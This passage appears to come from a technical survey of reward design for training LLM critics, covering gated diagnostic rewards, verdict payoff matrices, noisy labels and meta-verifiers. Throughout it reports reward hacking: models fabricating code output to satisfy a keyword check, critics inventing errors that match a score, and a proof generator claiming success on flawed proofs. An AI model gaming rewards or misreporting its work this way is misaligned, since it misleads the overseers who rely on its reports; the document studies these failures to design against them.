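With 10% of groups reversed, the training signal is on average 80% as strong and still in the right direction, though clipping complicates this a little. In the experiments, the average score on held-out problems stayed within 1 percentage point of the clean result of 89.0% when up to 20% of groups were reversed. It was 2.0 points lower at 30% and fell substantially from 40% on. These estimates are rough. At 20%, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

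However, Plesner and colleagues redrew the reversals each time a problem came up, so a problem with a wrong reward in one pass usually had a correct one in the next. A wrong verdict label stays wrong in every pass, so it would train the critic toward the wrong verdict in all five passes that Xiao and colleagues made through their data.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied labels that stay wrong and match the model's own mistakes. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using its own wrong answers to maths problems as the answer key. When every label was wrong, accuracy was 8.5 to 10 points lower than after training on correct labels, but the model earned 149% more reward on average because it only had to keep making its usual mistakes. This is an extreme form of the shared errors in the table above, and it shows why rising agreement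 with the labels is poor evidence that a critic is improving.

With 10% of labels wrong, the loss was only 1.5 points, not far from what Plesner and colleagues found. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, at least at the error rates one would hope for in practice. Gupta and Joshi attribute the remaining disagreement to the kind of error, because randomly reversed labels mostly slow learning, whereas labels that match the model's mistakes reinforce them.

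Real error rates can be higher. Zhu and Kang took answers labelled wrong from an earlier study, and 16.4% of them turned out to be right, because the answer key listed only one of several valid answers or the checker failed to recognise an equivalent one. They also checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset of questions with matching database queries, and corrected 372 of them (62%). Training on the uncorrected examples lowered accuracy by 5 to 12% across five models. A teacher that relied on such an answer key would often call a good answer INCORRECT and then have to find something wrong with it.

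For labels from models, Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which judges with at most 81% accuracy left the trained model worse than it was at the start, while judges with at least 92% accuracy improved it. These figures are a rough guide, because accuracy alone doesn't determine the outcome. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic with a check that wrongly accepted answers close to the correct one. They then halved the range, so that the check wrongly accepted only answers that were too high, or only ones that were too low. The check made fewer errors at the start of training, but the results were worse, probably because all the errors pushed the model in the same direction. By analogy, labels that err only by rejecting good answers may do more harm than slightly less accurate labels that err both ways, since they would steadily teach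 the critic to raise false alarms.

Egashira and colleagues found much worse outcomes when the check accepted any answer containing a certain word. When the word was "Certainly", the model added it and kept most of its reasoning, but its accuracy levelled off below the normal result. When the word was "python", the model wrote imitation code and made up the output. Gupta and Joshi give its final accuracy as 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under an error-free check.

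A verdict label is less open to this kind of abuse because it exists before the critic writes anything, so the critic's wording can't change it. The critic can only learn which answers the teacher tends to misjudge. If the teacher rejects answers that are vaguer than the key, for example, the critic can earn reward by calling vague answers INCORRECT. According to Gupta and Joshi, errors that a model can't trigger through its own output reduce accuracy gradually or stay limited. The collapse under "python" is a more serious warning for the scoring of the diagnosis, which does depend on the critic's wording.

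The training data can't reveal such errors. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves this for checks that accept every correct output and some wrong ones. The check's decisions would be the same whether or not the outputs it accepted were right, so no amount of logging can distinguish the two cases. In the paper's experiment, a small model had to replace digits according to given rules, and the check covered only the last two digits. After ordinary training, the check accepted 99.4% of the answers, but only 2.2% were correct.

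The remedy is to audit some of the accepted outputs with a reliable source. Moya and colleagues used the audits to correct each training step, which made accepted errors less likely without slowing the growth in acceptance. Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers raised correctness to 95.2%. They built the task to be easy to exploit, and their audits were always right, so real audits would probably achieve less.

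An audit of a critic could start with critiques whose verdicts match the label. Based on the table, people who checked 200 of these would expect to find about 5 wrong verdicts if the teacher's and critic's errors were independent, and about 19 if they were shared. A few days of checking could show whether the two are making the same mistakes.

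## Computing the gated reward and choosing its payoffs

Once every trajectory has a reference critique, a program can score whatever the critic writes about it. Xiao and colleagues use two formulas, one for each stage of reinforcement learning. The first stage mainly trains the verdict:

$$r^{(1)} = r_{\text{format}} + r_{\text{verdict}} + r_{\text{aux}}$$

The format reward is a small bonus, $\alpha$, for a well-formed critique and a heavy penalty, $-\gamma$, for a malformed one. The verdict reward comes from a table of payoffs. The auxiliary term penalizes critiques whose diagnostic fields are missing, very short or generic, such as a fix that instructs the generator to "search again" without specifying what to look for.

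The second stage adds the diagnostic reward and puts it behind the gate:

$$r^{(2)} = r_{\text{format}} + r_{\text{verdict}} + \mathbb{I}[\hat{v} = v^*]\,(r_{\text{DQA}} + r_{\text{aux}})$$

Here $\hat{v}$ is the critic's verdict, $v^*$ is the reference verdict, and the indicator $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The diagnostic reward, $r_{\text{DQA}}$, is the sum of separate rewards for the location, the reason and the fix. If the verdict is wrong, the critique still gets its format bonus and a (nearly always negative) verdict payoff, but a better explanation can't raise its total reward.

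### Scoring the location, the reason and the fix

For the location, the critic earns $\lambda_t$ if it names the right stage of the trajectory and a further $\lambda_i$ if it also gives the right step or document number.

To score the reason, the program uses F1 to measure the word overlap between the critic's text and the reference. In the *Third Man* example, the reference reason is "Welles acted in the film, but Carol Reed directed it", which has ten words. If the critic writes "Carol Reed directed the film, not Welles", six of its seven words appear in the reference, so precision is 6/7, recall is 6/10 and F1 is 0.71.

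This overlap, $s$, then passes through an exponential curve:

$$r_{\text{reason}} = R^{\max} \cdot \frac{e^{\beta s} - 1}{e^{\beta} - 1}$$

$R^{\max}$ is the largest possible reward for the reason, and $\beta$ sets how steep the curve is. With $\beta = 3$, overlaps of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 give 6%, 18% and 44% of the maximum. The curve probably helps because two sentences about the same film will share some names and common words even when their claims differ, so a low overlap is poor evidence of agreement and should get little reward.

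The drawback is that the critic gains most by reproducing the teacher's wording. "The generator confused an actor with the director" is a good reason, but it would earn about 2% of the maximum because it shares only the word "the" with the reference. The false statement "Welles directed the film, but Carol Reed acted in it" would earn the maximum because it contains the same ten words as the reference. Word overlap separates true reasons from false ones only to the extent that false ones tend to use different words.

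The score for the fix is a weighted average of word overlap and keyword coverage (the share of the reference's keywords that the critic mentions). This average goes through a curve of the same form. Counting keywords makes sense because a fix that names the right thing to search for is useful however it is phrased.

### The verdict payoffs and a worked example

Xiao and colleagues chose these payoffs for the verdict:

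| Critic's verdict | If the reference is CORRECT | If the reference is INCORRECT | If the reference is UNSURE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says CORRECT | 0.7 | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| Says INCORRECT | −1.0 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| Says UNSURE | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.0 |

The penalty for a false alarm is 1.0, over three times the penalty for passing a wrong answer. This difference is meant to make the critic conservative about flagging errors.

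The paper gives no values for the other constants, so the example below assumes a format bonus of 0.1, location rewards of 0.2 for the stage and 0.1 for the number, maximum rewards of 0.5 each for the reason and the fix, $\beta = 3$ for both, and equal weights for word overlap and keywords. The critic outputs INCORRECT, places the error in the generator's reasoning, gives the seven-word reason above, and proposes the fix "Search for Carol Reed's birthplace". The reference fix is "Look for Reed's birthplace", with "Reed" and "birthplace" as its keywords.

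| Part | Calculation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Valid | 0.10 (assumed) |
| Verdict | INCORRECT, matching the reference | 0.50 (from the paper) |
| Location | Right stage, no document number to match | 0.20 (assumed) |
| Reason | F1 of 0.71 earns 38% of 0.5 | 0.19 (assumed constants) |
| Fix | F1 of 0.67 and full keyword coverage average 0.83, which earns 59% of 0.5 | 0.29 (assumed constants) |
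| Auxiliary penalty | None | 0 |
| Total | | 1.28 |

If the critic had written CORRECT in the verdict field and left the rest unchanged, the gate would have closed and the total would have been 0.10 − 0.30 = −0.20.

### Four false alarms in one group

Suppose the answer under review is correct and the critic writes four critiques, all with the verdict INCORRECT. All four get the same format bonus and verdict payoff of −1.0, but a scorer gives their diagnoses 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0. Without gating, the standard deviation of their rewards is 0.28.

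| Critique | Diagnosis score | Advantage, ungated | Advantage, gated |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | +1.41 | 0 |
| B | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | −1.41 | 0 |

Without the gate, training makes critique A more probable and D less probable, though all four describe errors that don't exist. With the gate, the four rewards are equal, so the critic learns nothing from the group. Even a penalty for the false alarm has no effect, because all four critiques share it and GRPO subtracts the mean.

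In this group, the ungated reward has little effect on how likely the critic is to answer INCORRECT. All four critiques give that verdict and their advantages sum to zero, so their effects on its probability roughly cancel. The critic gets better at defending false alarms but doesn't necessarily raise more of them.

An ungated reward can directly favour a wrong verdict over a right one only if the group contains both and the wrong verdict's diagnosis score is higher by more than the gap in verdict payoffs. On a correct answer, the payoff for CORRECT is 1.7 higher than for INCORRECT. On an incorrect answer, the payoff for INCORRECT is only 0.8 higher than for CORRECT and 0.6 higher than for UNSURE. Under the constants assumed above, the diagnosis can add at most 1.3. Even a false alarm with the highest diagnosis score would therefore score below a bare verdict of CORRECT, but a well-argued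 defence of a wrong answer could outrank the right verdict. A designer could prevent this without a gate by keeping the diagnostic reward below 0.6, but that would weaken the incentive to explain errors well.

How often a false explanation earns a large bonus depends on the scorer. A false alarm would seldom get 0.8 from the word-matching that Xiao and colleagues use, because the reference for a correct answer presumably reports no error and so shares few words with a critique that describes one. False alarms can score higher with a judge that rates plausibility. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* describes a judge that rates critiques on whether they are specific, actionable, important, faithful, comprehensive and constructive, and averages the six ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, a polished false alarm could get 0.9 on five of these and 0.1 on faithfulness,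 for an average of 0.77. A gate should make much more difference with this kind of scorer.

### How sure the critic should be before it objects

The payoffs also determine how likely an error must be before the critic gains by reporting one. Xiao and colleagues don't calculate this, so the thresholds below come from arithmetic on their matrix and not from the paper. Suppose the reference verdict is either CORRECT or INCORRECT, and let $q$ be the probability that it is INCORRECT. The expected payoffs are

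$$\begin{aligned} \text{CORRECT:} \quad & 0.7(1-q) - 0.3q = 0.7 - q \\ \text{INCORRECT:} \quad & -1.0(1-q) + 0.5q = 1.5q - 1 \\ \text{UNSURE:} \quad & -0.1 \end{aligned}$$

The verdict INCORRECT has a higher expected reward than CORRECT when $2.5q > 1.7$, or $q > 0.68$. A critic that is 60% sure of an error therefore does better by answering CORRECT.

Whether 68% is the right threshold depends on what the generator does with the critique. Suppose a justified alarm leads it to fix a wrong answer with probability $f$, and a false alarm leads it to spoil a right one with probability $h$. Raising the alarm improves accuracy on average when $qf > (1-q)h$, so 68% is ideal if $h$ is about 2.1 times $f$. The generator is prompted to distrust the critique, which should make $h$ small, so the payoffs may set the threshold higher than necessary.

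*ReCrit* (2026) bases its rewards directly on these outcomes. It gives the largest reward for turning a wrong solution into a right one and the largest penalty for the reverse, with a smaller reward for keeping a right solution right and a small penalty for leaving a wrong one wrong. It argues against a symmetric reward on the grounds that rewarding every correct final answer equally can't encourage corrections without also encouraging needless changes.

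In the matrix of Xiao and colleagues, UNSURE is never the best choice. When the probability of an error is 68%, CORRECT and INCORRECT both have an expected payoff of 0.02, while UNSURE has −0.1. UNSURE is still not worth choosing if the reference verdict can also be UNSURE. A critic that chose CORRECT at random 70% of the time and INCORRECT otherwise would average 0.19, −0.06 and 0.01 when the reference verdict was CORRECT, INCORRECT and UNSURE respectively, compared with −0.1, −0.1 and 0 for always choosing UNSURE. The payoffs therefore discourage abstention under uncertainty, although the paper presents them as allowing it. The diagnostic reward could change this in the second stage if the critic could often tell which answers the teacher had labelled UNSURE. If every answer is either correct or incorrect, UNSURE would need a payoff above 0.02 to be worthwhile. With a payoff of 0.1, it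 would be the best choice when the probability of an error was between 60% and 73%.

Making abstention too attractive is also risky. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained a small model on grade-school maths problems with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty for a wrong answer. The model started out about 70% accurate, which puts the break-even penalty at 2.34. With a penalty four times as large, it ended up abstaining on at least 99% of the test problems, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training. A model that weighed each problem separately would presumably have kept answering those. The thresholds here therefore show the direction of the incentives, but a critic may not apply them answer by answer, because training tends to shift a model's behaviour on many inputs at once.

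### Dividing by the standard deviation

The 68% threshold also depends on the sizes of the payoffs affecting training, and standard GRPO removes much of that effect. If two critiques pass a correct answer and two reject it, the verdict rewards are 0.7, 0.7, −1.0 and −1.0. After GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. For an incorrect answer with the same split, the rewards are 0.5, 0.5, −0.3 and −0.3, and the advantages are again +1 and −1, so the heavier penalty for false alarms disappears. If every group looked like this, the critic would do best to object whenever an error was more than 50% likely.

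Bottman and Oblomkov point out that the same holds for any group with only two different rewards. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) supports this experimentally. It trained models to abstain when their confidence was below a stated target, and with the division, the models abstained about equally often whatever the target was.

Xiao and colleagues divide by the standard deviation. Some of the intended asymmetry probably remains, because groups with an UNSURE verdict, a malformed critique or varying diagnosis scores have more than two different rewards. Dropping the division, as Dr. GRPO does, would preserve all of the asymmetry.

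### How the diagnostic reward moves the threshold

In the second stage, a matching verdict also earns a diagnostic reward. Let $D_I$ be its average size when the critic rightly says INCORRECT, and $D_C$ its average size when the critic rightly says CORRECT. The expected rewards become

$$\begin{aligned} \text{CORRECT:} \quad & (0.7 + D_C)(1-q) - 0.3q \\ \text{INCORRECT:} \quad & -1.0(1-q) + (0.5 + D_I)q \end{aligned}$$

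and INCORRECT pays more when

$$q > \frac{1.7 + D_C}{2.5 + D_C + D_I}$$

The next table compares this threshold with the one for an ungated reward, assuming that a scorer without a gate would reward explanations of wrong verdicts as much as explanations of right ones. The ungated threshold is then $(1.7 + D_C - D_I)/2.5$.

| $D_C$ | $D_I$ | Threshold, gated | Threshold, ungated |
|---|---|---|---|
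| 0 | 0 | 68% | 68% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 57% | 48% |
| 0 | 1 | 49% | 28% |
| 1 | 1 | 60% | 68% |
| 1 | 0 | 77% | Never objects |

If only objections earn a diagnostic reward, averaging 1 point, the critic should object whenever an error is more than 49% likely. Even when gated, this reward can undo some of the caution the verdict payoffs were meant to create. The effect is much stronger without a gate, because false alarms also earn the reward. A critic would then gain by objecting to an answer that was 70% likely to be right.

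It isn't clear which row comes closest to CRITIC-R1, because the paper doesn't specify what the reference location, reason and fix contain when the answer is correct. If they hold a stock phrase such as "no error", the critic could learn to copy it and collect nearly the full diagnostic reward whenever it rightly passed an answer. $D_C$ might then be more than twice $D_I$, which would make the critic more cautious than the verdict payoffs alone would. Xiao and colleagues report that their critic raised fewer alarms after training, so the bonus for objecting can't have dominated, though the first stage could account for much of the drop.

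Making the average diagnostic reward equal for the two verdicts avoids the extreme cases, but the table shows that the gated threshold still falls to 60% when both averages are 1. Keeping it at exactly 68% requires $D_C$ to be 2.125 times $D_I$, the ratio of the two verdict gaps, 1.7 and 0.8. The designer could instead subtract from each diagnosis score the recent average for critiques with the same correct verdict. The bonus then averages zero for both verdicts, and the critic still gains by explaining an error better than it usually does. The designer would have to update the averages regularly as the critic improved, and keep the deductions small enough that a poorly explained correct verdict still earned more than a wrong one.

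### The penalties inside the gate

In the second stage, the gate also switches off the auxiliary penalties when the verdict is wrong. An empty critique with a wrong verdict is therefore not penalized for being empty, and it receives the same reward as a carefully written one with the same verdict.

This matters less when the critic is usually right, because it doesn't know whether its verdict matches the reference when it writes the rest. If its verdicts are right 80% of the time, it still faces 80% of the penalty on average. But on hard answers, where it is right perhaps 10% of the time, almost nothing discourages it from leaving the fields blank or writing something generic.

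A large penalty could even give the wrong verdict a higher reward. With a penalty of 1.0, an empty critique of a wrong answer would receive 0.5 − 1.0 = −0.5 for saying INCORRECT and −0.3 for saying CORRECT, leaving out the format bonus. The paper doesn't give the size of the penalty. Moving the penalty outside the gate, where it is in the first stage, would solve both problems. The argument for a gate doesn't apply to this penalty, since penalizing empty text can't reward a false explanation.

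### Scoring a probability instead of a verdict

A one-word verdict doesn't distinguish a critic that is 70% sure of an error from one that is 99% sure. The critic could instead state a probability $p$ that the answer is wrong and receive

$$r = 1 - (p - y)^2$$

where $y$ is 1 if the reference verdict is INCORRECT and 0 if it is CORRECT. The squared error is known as the Brier score. As *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* notes, it is a strictly proper scoring rule, which means that the expected penalty is smallest when the stated probability equals the true one. If an answer has a 70% chance of being wrong, stating 70% earns 0.79 on average, stating 50% earns 0.75, and stating 100% earns 0.70.

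A reward that rises or falls in proportion to the stated score doesn't have this property. *ProCrit* (2026) uses such a reward to train a critic that assesses draft judgements about whether images with text are sarcastic. High scores earn more on correct drafts and less on incorrect ones. A critic that was 70% sure a draft was wrong would do best to give it the lowest possible score, as if it were certain.

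If the critic reports honest probabilities, its users can choose how much suspicion justifies an objection and change that threshold without retraining. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives a squared-error reward from this idea by taking a reward for answering or abstaining at a given risk threshold and averaging it evenly over all thresholds from 0 to 1.

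Logarithmic scoring also favours honest probabilities, but its penalty has no upper limit, so a single confident verdict on a mislabelled answer could bring the critic an enormous penalty. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a further problem for generators, in which a model rewarded for both correct answers and accurate confidence could deliberately answer wrongly and state a confidence near zero to avoid the logarithmic penalty. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that models do exploit combined rewards through their stated confidence on practical datasets. A critic can't do this, because the answer it judges is already right or wrong.

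Adding a gated diagnostic reward would create a similar incentive to misreport, though. Suppose the gate treats any probability of at least 50% as a verdict of INCORRECT, and only correct objections earn a diagnostic reward, of 1 point. A critic that thinks an error is 45% likely expects 0.75 points if it reports 45%. Reporting 50% barely lowers its expected accuracy reward and adds a 45% chance of the extra point, for an expected total of 1.20. Equal diagnostic rewards for the two verdicts remove this incentive when the cut-off is 50%. For a cut-off of 68%, the reward for correctly accepting must again be 2.125 times the reward for correctly objecting.

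Dividing by the standard deviation would also spoil squared-error scoring. Suppose 70% of answers of a certain kind are wrong, and in each group half the critiques put the chance of error at 70% and half put it at 90%. The 90% critiques score 0.08 higher when the answer is wrong and 0.32 lower when it is right, so they do worse on average, as they should. After the division, their advantage is +1 when the answer is wrong and −1 when it is right. Wrong answers are more common, so training moves the critic towards 90%. Bottman and Oblomkov cite earlier work that found the division makes models trained with GRPO overconfident about outcomes that depend on chance.

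The evidence that squared-error scoring improves a critic's judgement is thin. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) used it to train a 4-billion-parameter model to detect reward hacking in other models' work. The model reasoned in writing and then gave a probability from 0 to 100, and only the probability affected the reward. The chance that a random example of hacking scored higher than a random clean one rose by about 0.018 on a dataset left out of training and by about 0.035 on familiar data, but neither gain was statistically significant. The average reward during training was 0.7 to 0.8, while a detector that answered 50 every time would earn 0.75. Formatting was part of the difficulty, as about a third of the outputs on the unfamiliar dataset still had no readable probability by the end of training. The training had neither rewarded nor penalised such outputs.

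### Payoffs when only one verdict can be proved

The matrix requires a reference verdict for every answer, but tests can prove only that a program is wrong, not that it is correct. Bottman and Oblomkov studied how to set payoffs for this case. Their model reads a Python function and labels it CORRECT or BUGGY. If it answers BUGGY, it must also give a counterexample, an input on which the function is supposed to fail. A checker runs the function on that input. The model receives $r$ if the checker accepts the counterexample and nothing if the checker rejects it. An answer of CORRECT receives $b$ without any check. A BUGGY verdict is therefore rewarded only if its explanation passes the check, which reverses the direction of Xiao and colleagues' gate.

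On a buggy program, CORRECT is a bluff that always earns $b$. If the model's counterexamples work with probability $p$, an honest attempt earns $pr$ on average. Honesty should therefore survive if $pr/b$ is greater than 1. A model whose counterexamples worked 73.5% of the time, trained with $b = 0.3$, gave these results after 100 steps:

| $pr/b$ | Reward for a counterexample | Buggy programs called BUGGY | Correct programs called CORRECT |
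|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 66% | 80% |
| 0.95 | 0.39 | 0% | 100% |
| 1.25 | 0.51 | 39% | 97% |
| 2.00 | 0.82 | 74% | 79% |
| 3.00 | 1.23 | 93% | 45% |

Just below the break-even point, the model stopped reporting bugs. At 1.25, its bug reports also fell to zero at first, then partly recovered. Bottman and Oblomkov attribute the fall to the correct programs in the training data. The model rightly learns to say CORRECT on those programs, and because it uses the same two verdicts for all programs, it becomes more likely to say CORRECT on buggy ones too. The effect fades once nearly all its verdicts on correct programs agree, since groups without disagreement have no influence on the verdict.

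With the reward for objections set at 3.00, the model instead generalized from rejecting buggy programs to rejecting most correct ones. By the paper's calculations, this begins at about 2.2. A second code model behaved similarly. When the first model trained on buggy programs alone, it soon called every correct program buggy too. Generous rewards for objections therefore produced false alarms, as the threshold arithmetic for the gate would suggest.

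The experiments also support checking explanations instead of giving them a flat average bonus. In a set of logic puzzles, the model could either bluff that a statement followed from given rules or prove that it didn't. Bottman and Oblomkov compared checking the proofs with a lottery that rewarded them at random, at the rate at which the untrained model's proofs were valid. At a $pr/b$ of 0.95, all four models trained with the check first became less honest and then recovered, ending with honest verdicts on 68 to 85% of the statements that didn't follow. All four trained with the lottery ended at 1% or less. Because the check rewarded only valid proofs, the model got better at writing them, and its success rate rose from 77% to about 86%, which lifted $pr/b$ above 1.

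This suggests starting with a generous payoff and cutting it later. On harder puzzles, a model trained from the start at a $pr/b$ of 0.92 was honest on 20 to 47% of such statements after 160 steps. A model first trained with rewards only for valid proofs, and then with the same payoffs, ended at 78 to 82%. Xiao and colleagues use the reverse order, training the verdict before the diagnosis, but they have labels for both verdicts and so don't have to reward an unchecked one.

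The models in these experiments had at most 3.8 billion parameters, and each code result comes from a single run. Bottman and Oblomkov deliberately left CORRECT unchecked in the reward, even though tests were available. They also left out the division by the standard deviation. They calculate that including it would move the break-even point in one of their puzzle settings from a $pr/b$ of 1 to about 0.77, but they didn't test this.

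Stronger critics need different payoffs, because $p$ varies so much between models. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) reports that when models judged code for hard problems from a programming competition, 53% of GPT-OSS-120B's counterexamples succeeded, compared with 97% of Claude Opus 4.8's. If we use these rates for $p$, the reward for a counterexample must be at least 1.9 times the reward for an unchecked CORRECT for GPT-OSS-120B, but only slightly higher than it for Claude Opus 4.8. Payoffs that gave GPT-OSS-120B a $pr/b$ of 2 would give Claude Opus 4.8 about 3.7, well above the value at which the small code models began to reject correct programs.

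## When the verdict is right but the explanation is wrong

Gating the explanation reward on a correct verdict stops a critic from earning reward by defending a wrong verdict, but it does much less to stop a critic from guessing the right verdict and making up its reasons. In Xiao and colleagues' reward scheme, a critic that correctly gives the verdict INCORRECT earns 0.5 even if its diagnosis earns nothing.

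Let $v$ be 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $d$ be 1 if the scorer accepts the explanation and 0 if it rejects it. An ungated reward is $v + d$, and a gated reward is $v(1 + d)$. A conjunctive reward is $v \times d$, which is 1 only when the verdict is right and the scorer accepts the explanation. For the table, we assume that the scorer rejects the wrong explanation of a right verdict but accepts the plausible explanation of a wrong one.

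| Critique | Sum, $v + d$ | Gate, $v(1 + d)$ | Product, $v \times d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdict, right explanation | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Right verdict, wrong explanation | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong verdict, plausible explanation | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Under GRPO, the choice between the gate and the product matters only in groups that contain both right and wrong verdicts, so the two differ less than the table suggests. If every critique in a group has the right verdict, the two rewards are $1 + d$ and $d$. The constant difference disappears when GRPO subtracts the mean, so the critic learns the same from both. If every verdict is wrong, both rewards are zero.

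Suppose a group contains three lucky guesses and one wrong verdict. The gate gives rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0, so each guess gets an advantage of 0.58, and training makes both the guess and its made-up reasons more probable. The product gives all four a reward of 0, so the critic learns nothing from the group. If one of the three guesses had a sound explanation instead, the gate would give rewards of 2, 1, 1 and 0. The two remaining guesses would receive exactly the average reward, so training would not change their probability. The product would make them less probable. A gate therefore reinforces bad explanations mainly on answers for which the critic rarely produces a good explanation.

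On those same answers, the product often provides no signal. If a critic guesses the verdict correctly half the time but gives a correct verdict with a sound explanation only 5% of the time, all eight critiques in a group will receive zero reward about 66% of the time ($0.95^8 \approx 0.66$). Under the gate, all eight rewards are equal less than 1% of the time, but the critic mostly learns which verdict to guess.

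The reward $v(c + d)$ is the gate when $c = 1$ and the product when $c = 0$, so values of $c$ between 0 and 1 give options in between. A small positive $c$ would keep some signal about the verdict while giving a lucky guess little reward. Training could also start with a reward for the verdict and switch to a product once the critic often explains its verdicts well.

### Checking whether the reported errors exist

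*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) took roughly this second route with a critic of mathematical proofs. The critic lists the problems it finds in a proof, then gives a score as its verdict. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a proof with minor errors or omitted details gets 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error gets 0. Mathematicians scored a sample of model-written proofs to provide the reference scores.

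At first, the critic's reward depended only on its format and its score. If the critic gave a score of $s'$ and the expert gave $s$, the score reward was

$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

This left a loophole. If an expert had scored a proof 0.5, the critic could earn the full reward by also scoring it 0.5 and listing errors that weren't there.

To close the loophole, Shao and colleagues trained a meta-verifier, a model that checks whether the problems named in a critique exist and justify its score. Experts first rated the quality of the critic's analyses as 0, 0.5 or 1. The meta-verifier then learned by reinforcement learning to predict these ratings, with the same kind of format and score rewards as the critic. Its rating, $R_{\text{meta}}$, became a third factor in the critic's reward:

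$$R = R_{\text{format}} \times R_{\text{score}} \times R_{\text{meta}}$$

Suppose the expert scored a proof 0.5. A critique that also scores it 0.5 but invents every error has a score reward of 1 and a meta-verifier rating of 0, so its total reward is 0. A critique that scores the proof 0 but describes a real gap might have a score reward of 0.5 and a rating of 0.5, so its total reward would be 0.25. A gate of the form $R_{\text{score}}(1 + R_{\text{meta}})$ would reverse the order, giving 1 to the critique with invented errors and 0.75 to the one that describes a real gap.

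The two factors also catch different mistakes. If a critic reports no problems in a flawed proof, the meta-verifier has little to reject, but the critic loses reward for giving the proof a perfect score. If a critic reports problems that don't exist but its score still matches the expert's, only the meta-verifier can reduce its reward.

On held-out proofs, the average quality of the critic's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed equally accurate. However, the meta-verifier that measured this rise had also supplied the training reward, so the result shows that the critic learned to write analyses the meta-verifier rates highly. Experts might have found a smaller improvement, because a critic can also learn which flaws the meta-verifier fails to detect. The average was already 0.85 before the change, so the product was seldom zero, and the experiment provides little evidence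 about training with a product when good explanations are rare.

Shao and colleagues then used the meta-verifier to label new proofs without experts:

1. The critic analyses each proof $n$ times.
2. The meta-verifier checks every analysis that reports a problem $m$ times, and the analysis counts as valid if most of the checks confirm it.
3. If at least $k$ valid analyses give the lowest score that any analysis gave, that score becomes the label.
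4. If no analysis reports a valid problem, the proof gets a label of 1.
5. Otherwise, the proof goes to an expert or out of the dataset.

The procedure depends on reported errors being easier to confirm than to find. If each analysis had a 20% chance of finding a subtle error, 16 independent analyses would have a 97% chance of finding it at least once. But analyses by one model are hardly independent, and an error that the model can't detect at all would lead to a label of 1 however many analyses it ran. The critic also learned to do the meta-verifier's job during training, so it could easily share mistakes with the labels. Shao and colleagues replaced human labelling with this procedure in their last two rounds of training. They say that quality checks found good agreement with experts, but don't give a figure.

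The same product was also used to train a generator to criticise its own proofs. When asked to write and assess a proof in one go, the generator tended to claim success even if the separate critic easily found flaws. Its new reward was 0.76 times the proof's score plus 0.24 times the product for its self-assessment. A worthless proof with an accurate assessment could earn 0.24, while the same proof assessed as perfect would earn nothing. A correct proof that the generator recognised as correct would earn 1.

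The final system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, with experts marking the proofs. These results are much better evidence that the whole method works than the meta-verifier's own ratings are. They don't show how much the meta-verifier contributed, because the system also generated and checked a very large number of proofs for each problem.

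### Comparing the critic's reasons with people's reasons

When people have written down why they prefer one answer, a scorer can compare the critic's reasons with theirs. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines "rationale consistency" as the share of human reasons that the critic recovers, with partial credit for partial matches. GPT-5 splits each human explanation from HelpSteer3 into separate reasons and removes vague or repeated ones. The critic lists its own reasons, usually five, and another model pairs them with the human ones. Each reason can belong to only one pair, so a single broad remark can't match several human reasons.

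In one example, a user asks for advertisements of at most 100 characters for a game called Tips, with the message that playing in advance relieves stress. Human experts prefer response B. They note that response A omits the game's name, uses hashtags and exceeds the limit, and that B leaves out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both choose B. o3 gives three of the experts' four points. o3-mini gives none of them, and instead praises B for its emoji and for a heading that says the advertisements are under 100 characters.

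Over the whole dataset, o3-mini chose the right answer about as often as o3, but its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. The best of the 19 models recovered only about 40% of the human reasons, though some of the missed reasons may reflect legitimate disagreement.

Wang, Liu and colleagues call correct verdicts with wrong explanations "deceptive alignment". That term usually refers to a model with aims of its own that behaves well during training so that its developers won't change those aims. These experiments give no evidence of such a motive. A critic that praises emoji has more likely learned a shortcut that was good enough for choosing the right label.

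To train critics, they multiplied a reward for the right label by the average precision of the critic's reasons. Average precision rewards a critic for putting matching reasons near the top of its list:

$$AP = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{k} P_k \, m_k$$

Here $H$ is the number of human reasons, $m_k$ is 1 if the critic's $k$th reason matches one of them and 0 otherwise, and $P_k$ is the fraction of the critic's first $k$ reasons that match. Suppose there are three human reasons and the critic gives four, two of which match. If the matches come first and third, the average precision is $(1 + 2/3)/3 = 0.56$. If they come third and fourth, it is $(1/3 + 1/2)/3 = 0.28$.

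If the two matches come first and second, the score is 0.67. The critic could then add ten invented reasons at the end of its list without lowering the score, and one of them might match by chance and raise it. Unmatched reasons do lower the F1 score used in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*.

The product improved accuracy over a reward for the label alone on two benchmarks for judging answers:

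| Critic | Reward | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Label only | 83.6% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | Product | 86.7% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Label only | 84.9% | 75.7% |
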